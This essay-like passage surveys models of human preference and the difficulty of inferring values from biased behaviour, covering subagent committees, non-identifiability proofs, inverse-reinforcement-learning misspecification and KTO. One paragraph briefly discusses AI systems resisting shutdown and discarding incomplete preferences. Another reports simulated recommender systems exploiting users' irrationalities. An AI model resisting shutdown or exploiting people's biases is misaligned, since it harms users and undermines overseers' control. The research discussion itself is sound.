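Strict unanimity is probably too strong a requirement for people. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* proposes a looser rule, that a person changes her behaviour when her mind as a whole judges that the change is probably for the better and no heavily weighted subagent blocks it. This rule is more plausible but harder to test, because someone has to specify how much weight each subagent has.

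### The case for a single utility function

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, another researcher on AI alignment, had persuaded him that the committee was leaving gains on the table. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with a pizza that two people, John and David, have to share. They start with some pizza and get a few random offers to swap it for another. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

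| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so before any offers arrive, they agree that John will give up his veto on the first swap and David will give up his on the second.

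Suppose that over 100 dinners the deal turns 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The two men eat as much anchovy as before, but 10 more pepperoni pizzas and 10 fewer mushroom ones, so each man is 10 units better off. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the deal might favour one man. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether each man gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

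The trick works whenever a person prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. If no three options fit this pattern, every missing preference behaves like a tie, and we can sort the options into ranked groups and number them, which gives a utility function. A person without a utility function is therefore following a dominated strategy, one that is worse by her own preferences than another she could follow. The only committees with no further deals to make are those that act as if they had one utility function.

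The same argument applies to the mug. Suppose the woman is offered $5 for a mug she owns about as often as she is offered the chance to buy one for $4. Her committee refuses both offers. If it accepted both, the $3 member would gain $2 from each sale and lose $1 on each purchase, while the $7 member would lose $2 on each sale and gain $3 from each purchase. After one sale and one purchase, both members would be $1 better off than if the committee had refused.

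Once they make this deal, she acts as if a mug were worth some single amount between $4 and $5. Because the amount is the result of a bargain, it depends on which offers the members expected and how hard each of them pushed, as well as on how much they like mugs. A value learner that observed only her choices after the deal would find them consistent and might mistake the amount for her true value for mugs.

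Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive rather than rigorous and list its weak points. Oddly, the members ignore the future while trading but think about it carefully when they make the deal. If John and David disagree about which offers are coming, there may be no deal that both find attractive.

### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

The question mattered to the philosopher Elliott Thornley because he had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being switched off. If such preferences always led to dominated strategies, a capable system might get rid of them. Thornley argued that someone who lacks a preference between two options is not committed to keeping the one she has. She may take either, and she can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

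Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule in 2023. Roughly, the agent picks any plan still acceptable to her that was not worse, by her own preferences, than another plan she could have followed. He proved that an agent who reasons backwards with this rule never follows a plan that foreseeably leaves her worse off, even under uncertainty.

Suppose the woman owns a mug, has no use for another, and knows that a dealer will offer her $5 for it today and offer to sell it back for $4 tomorrow. She has three plans:

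- She can refuse to sell, and end up with the mug.
- She can sell and not buy back, and end up with $5.
- She can sell and buy back, and end up with the mug and $1.

Both members of her committee prefer the mug and $1 to the mug alone, which rules out refusing to sell. They disagree about the other two plans, and she may follow either plan. She avoids the dominated plan without deciding whether she would rather have $5 or the mug and $1.

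This seems right as an answer to the claim that incomplete preferences force anyone into a dominated strategy. Only the habit of keeping what one has does that, and Wentworth built that habit into the committee. It is less clear that the woman would still look like someone with gaps in her preferences. In the case where offers of $5 and $4 keep arriving, if she always sells and never buys, we can say that she values a mug at less than $4. If she does both, she values it at between $4 and $5, and if she always buys and never sells, at more than $5. The only policy that fits no price is refusing both, which is the dominated one.

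Over a run of similar offers, a sensible person with gaps in her preferences may be hard to distinguish from someone without such gaps. Petersen argued that the gaps can still persist, because she need not settle them the same way next time, though his guarantees are weaker for an agent who doesn't know what choices lie ahead. Wentworth doubted that decision trees are a good picture of an agent's surroundings. Petersen replied that his results assume nothing about how large or complex the tree is.

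The original committee model still describes people better than the improved one, in which the members make a deal. Most of Chapman and colleagues' participants asked more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy one, so if these people contain committees, the members have not made the deal. The experienced traders at List's sports-card shows behave more like people whose committees have made it.

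### Three ways of valuing an action

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI risk, turned to neuroscience for an account of what happens in a person's head, which the committee argument does not provide. He described a theory, drawn from work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in which three brain systems each assign values to the available actions.

The goal-directed (or "model-based") system predicts what an action will lead to and how good that would be. The habitual ("model-free") system stores how well each action has worked out in the past, but not why. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. The goal-directed system can work out that the lever is no longer worth pressing, while the habitual system will go on favouring it until pressing it has turned out badly. The Pavlovian system makes animals approach good things and back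 away from bad ones, even when this is useless. In one experiment, animals kept running towards food that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

Muehlhauser suggested that the goal-directed system might contain something like a utility function, hidden by noise from the other two systems. If so, a value learner could extract that function and ignore the rest. He also relayed Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that this sounded too convenient, and that love and friendship might be in the other two systems.

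The division has since become less clear. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, apply the distinction between model-based and model-free learning within the Pavlovian system, so the distinction no longer separates that system from the others. Some researchers now argue that habits involve no values, only a tendency to repeat past actions. On that view, if a woman drives to her old office on a Saturday out of habit, her choice is not evidence of where she wanted to go.

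A good test for habit is to change what an action leads to and see whether the person keeps doing it. If a man keeps buying the same newspaper after his favourite columnist has left, and can't say why, a system should be slow to conclude that he values the paper. One trial would not settle the question, since he might buy it for another reason, such as the crossword.

### Looking for the parts in the brain

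In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues found patterns of brain activity that seemed to match the planner and the doer. They scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, sooner gift certificates and larger, later ones. A group of regions linked to emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum, was more active when one of the options was available that day. Regions of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in all the choices. When an immediate reward was on offer and people chose to wait, these prefrontal and parietal regions were relatively more active.

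But people value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so a region that simply tracked how attractive the options were would also respond more strongly to money today. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the two explanations in 2007. They offered people $20 at once or a larger sum after a delay, and used each person's choices to estimate how steeply she discounted. If the reward regions belonged to an impatient doer, their activity should have fallen with delay faster than the person's own valuations did. It fell at about the same rate as those valuations, and so more steeply in less patient people.

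This is strong evidence against an impatient subagent in the ventral striatum. It is weaker evidence against subagents in general, because a single signal could be the outcome of a conflict between them. Later work gives some support to a division between valuing a thing and acting on that value. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt people's left lateral prefrontal cortex. The people then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. Todd Hare and colleagues had found in 2009 that when dieters resisted unhealthy food, a lateral prefrontal region seemed to adjust a single value signal elsewhere in the brain so that it reflected health as well as taste.

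These results look more like one valuation that self-control can adjust than like two agents with separate aims. Levine and Fudenberg's model, which includes a cost of self-control, comes closest to this, especially in its single-agent version. The planner, the doers and the committee members are probably best regarded as descriptions of behaviour. They can still be good descriptions, just as an economist can describe a firm as wanting profits without locating that desire in any one part of the firm.

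### What a value learner would have to infer

Even as descriptions, the models give a value learner different jobs to do. In each of them, it has to learn what the members want and also something about how they interact:

| Model | What else the learner has to infer |
|---|---|
| Planner and doers | How far the planner managed to restrain the doer on each occasion |
| Dual self | What else was on the menu, and how costly self-control was at the time |
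| Successive selves | What the person thought her choice would mean for later ones |
| Master and slave | Which values the master assigned, and what would make it change them |
| Committee with vetoes | The values of members who never cast a deciding veto, and any deals between members |
| Three valuation systems | Which system produced each action |

The committee is harder to infer than it looks, because the woman's two prices for a mug reveal only its extreme members, one at $3 and one at $7. There might be ten more members who value the mug at $3.50, and her prices would be the same. If the system took a vote or an average, those ten would determine the result.

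Choosing the wrong model can do more harm than choosing none. Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. If she is a planner struggling with her doers, the system should help her stop. If Alexander's model describes her better, she wants to stop partly to make a good impression, and the part of her that runs her life has no such plan. To test which model fits, the system could privately offer to cancel her cigarette order from next month. A planner would accept, and someone who only wanted to look good to her friends would have no reason to. But in Alexander's model the unconscious also has to keep up appearances in front of the woman herself, so it might let her accept and then lead her to buy cigarettes at a shop on the way to work.

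## Proofs that behaviour alone does not identify a person's values

A system that does not know why a woman smokes might rule out some explanations by watching her for longer or offering her more choices, such as the chance to cancel her cigarette order, but it could not identify her values from observation alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that even if a system knew what she would do in every possible situation, it could still attribute any values to her, as long as it also attributed suitable mistakes to her.

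### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. (This planner is not the far-sighted member of Shefrin and Thaler's model. It is the whole process by which a person gets from values to actions, including all her biases.) A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

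p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy π completely, which separates the problem from any shortage of data. The observer can predict everything she will do, including what she will say if someone asks what she wants. It has nothing more to learn from watching her, and its remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

Suppose a woman either owns a mug and is offered $5 for it, or has none and is offered one for $5. She can accept or decline in each case, so there are four possible policies, and hers is to decline both offers.

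The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the same policy, which in her case is "decline both offers". This planner gives her policy for every reward function, so she might love mugs, hate them or care only about something unrelated.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but the ambiguity it shows is worse than those already known in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the known ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so a learner does not need to tell a reward function from its double. Others disappear once the learner has seen an optimal agent act in enough different environments, but this one can remain however many tasks the learner observes.

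Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
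| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Every decision she makes is the worst available |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. A system that accepted the first would have no reason to do anything for her. One that accepted the second would leave her alone, even if she were the smoker who wants to quit. One that accepted the third would try to reverse everything she did.

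### How badly an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant has to act for the woman without knowing her reward function. Its regret is how much less reward she gets than she would have got under the best policy for her. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have.

The proof comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive false reward signals. It pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose R is the reward function for which the best and worst policies differ most in total reward, with the best earning M and the worst earning m. The assistant's policy earns some total V between m and M.

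regret if her reward function is R: M − V

regret if her reward function is −R: (−m) − (−V) = V − m

The second line follows because negating the rewards makes the worst policy the best one. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more, and no policy can have a regret greater than M − m. The woman's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the assistant cannot rule out either.

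Half of the maximum is no better than what an assistant would get by tossing a coin. In a single decision between two options, a coin toss would pick the wrong one half of the time, whichever the person prefers.

Everitt and colleagues found this worst-case bound unsurprising because they had placed no restriction on how the observed reward could relate to the true one. The result was not new in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper either. A reviewer for the machine learning conference that accepted the paper recommended putting less emphasis on this result and more on the argument about simplicity (NeurIPS, 2018).

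### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Two accounts of a person's values may always predict the same behaviour, yet an assistant that acted on one might do the opposite of an assistant that acted on the other. Physical theories with identical predictions do not create this problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Scientists would usually prefer general relativity because it is simpler (Occam's razor), but an engineer launching a satellite could use either theory and get the same answer.

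Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether Occam's razor can identify the right pair. They measure each pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

A program that contains the simplest pair compatible with her behaviour needs only a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy. It needs only a little more to turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, "Reward 1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise" takes about a line. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

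A similar argument applies to the reverse of her values. If we negate the reward function in any sensible account of her, and have the planner negate whatever reward function it receives before using it, the two changes cancel out and her policy stays the same. So every sensible account of her has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which she wants exactly the opposite.

Both arguments depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character 0 and every other account takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the extra code described above adds at most a small number of bits, c. They admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem, and they do not estimate c.

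The size of c matters because, in the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so one only ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on its constant, but still expected the central claim to hold.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity would count against it. They give three reasons:

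- A reasonable account must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It would have to explain, for instance, why an arbitrary number seems to shift people's prices more for chocolate than for wine.
- It must also include judgements about rationality that behaviour does not determine. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about the choices Allais described, they disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
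- People have looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

These reasons do not prove the conjecture. If a person's choices come from values and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that predicts her may compute both. The reasonable account would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the conjecture would be false. But simplicity would still not clearly favour the reasonable account, since the degenerate accounts and the reversed one would be about as short.

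Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a program could treat the woman as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

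| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits her behaviour with some planner | Proved |
| Any policy an assistant follows risks at least half of the maximum regret | Proved, for the worst case |
| The three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair | Proved, if the programming language is reasonable |
| Reversing a person's values gives an account of about the same complexity | Proved, if the programming language is reasonable |
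| Accounts that people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured |

### Six explanations of one trader

The degenerate pairs are so strange that they may seem to be a technicality. But some of the other compatible pairs are explanations that economists take seriously. Suppose that the mug trader will buy a mug only for less than $3 and sell one only for more than $7. Each row below fits every trade she would make, at any price, and the last two columns give what an assistant should do for her at $5:

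| What she values | How her planner works | If she owns a mug | If she has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug at $5, and avoiding a trade at $2 | Makes no mistakes | Keep it | Do not buy |
| A mug at $3 | Adds $4 to the value of a mug she owns | Sell it | Do not buy |
| A mug at $7 | Takes $4 off the value of a mug she could buy | Keep it | Buy one |
| The reverse of the first row | Picks what is worst for her | Sell it | Buy one |
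| The reverse of the second row | Reverses her values, then makes the seller's mistake | Keep it | Buy one |
| The reverse of the third row | Reverses her values, then makes the buyer's mistake | Sell it | Do not buy |

At $5, the assistant could refuse both trades, only sell, only buy, or accept both, and each choice is right under at least one explanation. If a mug is worth $3 to her and the assistant believes it is worth $7, it will buy one for $5 and leave her $2 worse off. If a mug is worth $7 to her and the assistant believes it is worth $3, it will sell hers for $5, and she will again lose $2. An assistant that copied her would make neither trade. She would end up no worse off than if she had chosen for herself, but if she is making a mistake, the assistant would repeat it.

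The reversed explanations are absurd, since in the last two rows she would have to want as little money as possible. But her trades do not rule this out. Asking her would not rule it out either, because her answer is also an action, and a planner that reverses her values can make her say the opposite of what she wants.

Looking inside a person's brain might reveal more about her values than watching her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her brain, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the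 cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, engineers assume a single planner, usually the softmax rule with exponential discounting, and look for a reward function that fits the observed behaviour. If the assumption is exactly right and there is enough data, the learned reward function will rank all policies correctly.

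Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine what can happen when the assumption about how preferences produce behaviour is slightly wrong. They measure the error by comparing how the true and learned reward functions rank policies. An error of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means the two functions are almost unrelated.

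By this measure, the learner can be wrong about β, the number for how reliably a person picks the better option, without harm as long as everything else is right. But if it is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

To see how a small mistake can have such a large effect, suppose a woman can walk straight home from work, which is worth 0 to her, or stop at a café first. She multiplies the reward of the next step by 0.91, but the learner assumes she multiplies it by 0.9.

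| Reward function | Stopping at the café | Walking home from the café | Total at 0.9 | Total at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

At a discount rate of 0.9, both functions give the café a total of 1, so they predict the same behaviour and the learner may choose the second. At her real discount rate, the second function gives the café a total of −9, so an assistant that relied on it would send her straight home.

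Nothing about this woman suggests numbers like 901 and −1,000, and a learner that favoured small numbers would avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might help, as long as the true one is not excluded. They also acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, so their theorems do not show that errors this large are common. But estimates of how people discount vary so much that a learner will nearly always have the rate a little wrong, so the guarantee is not available in practice.

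Inaccurate observation can be as harmful as an inaccurate model. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner that changes smoothly with the reward function, as the softmax rule does, two reward functions can rank policies in nearly opposite orders and still produce almost identical behaviour. A learner that was slightly wrong about how often the woman does each thing could therefore mistake one reward function for the other.

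### What hyperbolic discounting hides

The learner in the café example would have been safe from error if it had been given the woman's discount rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even the discount rate may not be enough to identify the values of people who discount hyperbolically.

In one example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising there is worth −16, and the benefits, which come one step later, are worth 30. With a k of 1 per step, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

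Skalse and Abate describe three ways someone in this position might plan. A resolute person keeps to her original plan, so she joins and exercises. A naïve person joins expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and does not join. With exponential discounting, all three would behave alike.

Suppose the learner knows that a woman is naïve, and knows her k. It still cannot tell the reward function in the example from this alternative:

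| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits | Advantage of joining, at the start | Advantage of exercising, once she has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each choice's advantage over going home is the same in both rows, so the softmax rule predicts the same behaviour. Under the original function, exercise would do her good, but her impatience stops her. Under the alternative, she likes having a membership and gets nothing from exercise. An assistant designed to help her overcome her impatience should urge her to go to the gym in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

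Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that must end after a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that predicts the same behaviour for the person as she is, but different behaviour if she discounted the next step at another rate. They mostly leave out environments that never end, where a hyperbolic discounter's total reward can be infinite, and they do not try to determine which of the three planners best describes people.

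Observing the woman in a different environment might distinguish the two functions. If the gym could give her the benefits immediately, exercising would be worth 14 on the original function and −1 on the alternative. But this test requires the learner to know her planner already, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about learners that do not.

### How people manage it

One objection to these proofs is that people infer each other's values every day. A friend can usually tell whether someone who missed a party wanted to stay at home or forgot the date, and other friends usually agree.

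Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's values from behaviour, but argue that the theorem applies to people too. Since the behaviour is compatible with every conclusion, people who reach similar conclusions must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. An example from Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, and programmers may add them without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in their data.

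This answer is convincing but incomplete. People are built alike, so each person can use herself as a rough model of the others. That is a strong assumption, and it is not automatically built into a machine. A system trained on human writing could learn to predict which actions people would call mistakes. But treating those judgements as correct would be a further assumption, because people can agree and still be wrong.

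Even in ordinary cases, the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two inferences. A man drinks coffee every morning, and a system concludes that he would rather not but cannot wake up without it. The same man has never tried heroin, and the system concludes that he is making a mistake, because he would act as if he wanted it once he had tried it. Most people would find the first inference plausible and the second appalling, although both discount his behaviour by attributing an error to him.

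The theorem also does not establish how many assumptions a learner needs. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough, with data supplying the rest. Assuming only that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want would rule out the bottom half of the mug trader's table, but it would not help a learner choose between the explanations in the top half.

### The danger of knowing someone's biases

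Suppose a system has good assumptions and correctly concludes that a mug is worth $3 to the trader, who overprices whatever she owns. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if she would refuse $5 for it, a system that maximises her reward has a reason to overrule her, either by making the decision for her or by changing how she makes it. They note that their formal model does not yet include self-determination, which is what most people would object to losing.

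Gorman and Armstrong are also concerned about systems with goals other than the person's good. They simulated recommendation systems that choose one video a day for a user from 1,000 options, with the aim of getting the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watches the whole video is

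exp(−D² − E²)

where D measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and E how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The user benefits only from a small D, and gets 10 − 100 × D² from watching, compared with 0 from doing something else.

Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew the users' preferences and irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of the videos on average, but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system with the same knowledge that always chose the video closest to the users' preferences got them to finish only 46%, but gave them an average reward of about +3.

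Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that started with partial knowledge of their users and learned the rest from what those users watched. A system that started with only a user's preferences did the least harm, but became more harmful as it discovered the user's irrationalities. One that started with only the irrationalities began by exploiting them as much as possible and became less harmful as it learned the preferences. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. It would therefore be better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce the values from behaviour.

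The simulation illustrates this argument more than it tests it, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that appealing to irrationalities gets videos watched and does nothing for users. Whether users end up worse off overall also depends on the arbitrary value of 10 assigned to a perfect match. If that value were 15, even the system that exploited users would leave them better off on average, though by less than the other system. The system that served its users had as much information about their weaknesses as the one that harmed them, so the harm came from combining that information with the wrong goal.

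The advice to learn values directly is also hard to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a system cannot infer values from behaviour alone without assuming something about biases. People would have to supply some of the answers, and Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to labelled examples, which supply answers in this way.

Exploiting people is easier than helping them, because it requires only predicting what they will do. A shop that knew the mug trader's two prices could send her a mug on free trial and then ask for $6 to keep it. She would pay, because she won't give up a mug for less than $7, even though she would never have bought one for more than $3. The shop makes the sale whether a mug is really worth $3 or $7 to her, but an assistant trying to help her would have to find out which.

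## Tests of algorithms that infer preferences from biased behaviour

An algorithm can infer whether a mug is worth $3 or $7 to its owner only if its designers assume something about the mistakes she makes. Researchers have tried several such assumptions, but they cannot check the results directly against what a person really values. They have instead scored their algorithms against substitutes, such as a reward function they programmed into a simulated person or the opinions of other people. How much a good score means depends mostly on which substitute they used.

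### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could recognise when people regularly do things they would rather not do, such as smoking when they wish to quit. They drew street maps with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. On one map, Alice heads for the cafe by the shortest route, but passes a donut store and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that store and reaches the cafe.

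Alice's route is a poor way to get either meal. If she wanted donuts all along, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Evans and colleagues explain Alice's and Beth's routes by hyperbolic discounting. Alice is naive, meaning she does not foresee that she will change her mind on the way, while Beth is sophisticated and does foresee this.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 to each woman, a meal at the cafe is worth 24, and k is 1 per step. The nearer donut store is 4 steps from the start and the other is 5. The cafe is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the long one.

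| | Nearer donut store | Donut store on the short route | Cafe by the short route | Cafe by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Value one step from the second donut store | – | 5.0 | 4.8 | – |

Alice sets out for the cafe by the short route because it has the highest value at the start. One step from the donut store, she finds donuts more attractive and goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end in donuts, so it is worth only 1.7 to her, and the long route is the best remaining option.

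These explanations work only for a narrow range of values. With the same distances and a donut worth 10, Alice's route requires the cafe to be worth between 18 and 25, and Beth's between 22 and 25. Above 25, both women would walk past the donut store without stopping.

The algorithm infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from the route they took. It starts with a large set of possible people who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how randomly they choose. It then shifts probability towards those who would have been likely to take the observed route.

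Because the algorithm infers all these things together, a conclusion about one depends on the others. Suppose the noodle shop is closed, and Beth may not know it. Her long route might mean that she was heading for noodles and settled for the cafe. If she probably thought the shop was open, the algorithm raises its estimate of how much she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence of how much she likes them.

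### Two lunches out of three

In one example, a person eats lunch at the donut store twice and takes the detour to the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and explains the cafe visit as random error. The algorithm, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe.

It can reach this conclusion because the detour is strong evidence, while the donuts are weak evidence. Someone who prefers the cafe but is easily tempted will often eat donuts, so two such lunches do little to rule her out. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk a long way round to avoid them. To see how this can work, suppose the tempted cafe-lover has a 70% chance of eating donuts on each of the two occasions and a 35% chance of taking the detour. Suppose the donut-lover's chances are 90% and 15%. These numbers are made up, but they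 happen to give the same answer:

cafe-lover: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.17

donut-lover: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.12

If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers the cafe is now 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12), or about 0.59. Random error is the main alternative explanation of the detour, so this probability is higher if the algorithm initially assigns a higher probability to people choosing carefully.

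Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that she preferred the cafe. This is weak support, because their margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 people gives a margin of about 14. The 54% also can't be compared directly with a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, because if every judge had been 59% sure of it, all of them would have picked the cafe.

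Two other experiments tested how people explain the routes. In one, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a liking for the cafe, and then saw Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the other, 71 people explained one of the routes in their own words without seeing any earlier lunches. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, some suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer donut store. The algorithm's three most plausible explanations of each route were the same as theirs.

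So the algorithm's inferences roughly match people's, and it can identify a systematic conflict between what someone plans and what she does. But Alice and Beth are drawings, so they have no real preferences to check the inferences against. The algorithm was tested against the judges' answers, and if the judges share a mistaken idea about temptation, agreement with them doesn't show that the algorithm is right. Evans and colleagues make finding another standard a priority.

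The example also suggests that a system should look for signs that the smoker tries to avoid buying cigarettes. A strong liking for them is enough to explain her purchases alone, but if she also walks the long way home to avoid the tobacconist, temptation becomes the better explanation.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues had to write hyperbolic discounting into their algorithm by hand. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's bias from data. They simulated people with biases such as naive and sophisticated discounting, and trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour.

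Behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planner from their reward function, so the algorithm needed an extra assumption. One version was given the true rewards for some of the tasks. Another initially assumed that people plan nearly optimally. The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but a neural network only approximates a planner, and its approximation errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

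In 2021 Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, also using simulated people, measured how much it matters to model a bias correctly. An algorithm that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could estimate her reward function less accurately than if it had ignored her behaviour. But when the algorithm modelled the bias correctly, an irrational person could reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational one.

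Alice's case shows how this is possible. If she did not discount and did not mind walking, she would go to the cafe whenever it was worth more to her than a donut, so her arrival there would show only that its value was above 10. Because she discounts and is naive, her turning aside shows that the cafe is worth between 18 and 25. An algorithm that modelled her as noisily rational would instead infer that she preferred donuts. Even the right kind of model can mislead if its discount rate is wrong. With a k of 0.5, it would put the cafe's value between about 17 and 20, which rules out the true value of 24.

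Both studies scored their algorithms against reward functions that the researchers had programmed. This makes the scores reliable, but the tests leave out the hardest part of the problem. The smoker has no programmed reward function to compare against, so researchers would first have to decide which of her wishes to include in one.

### A prospect-theory value function for chatbots

In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues brought prospect theory into the training of language models with a method called KTO, after Kahneman and Tversky. It requires only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, instead of a comparison between two answers. The method gives each answer a reward r, which measures how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. It then compares r with a reference point z, the average of this reward over the model's own answers:

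value of a desirable answer = λ<sub>D</sub> × σ(β(r − z))

value of an undesirable answer = λ<sub>U</sub> × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that turns a difference in utility into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the language model to maximise the average value. Developers can set λ<sub>U</sub> above λ<sub>D</sub> so that bad answers count for more than good ones, much as losses count for more than gains in prospect theory.

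An algorithm that corrected loss aversion would estimate how much a person exaggerates losses, then remove the exaggeration. If a seller with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 asked $8 for her mug, it would value the mug at $4. In theory, KTO does the opposite, because it maximises the distorted value. If loss aversion is a bias, KTO optimises for that bias, but no correction is needed if people are right to mind losses more.

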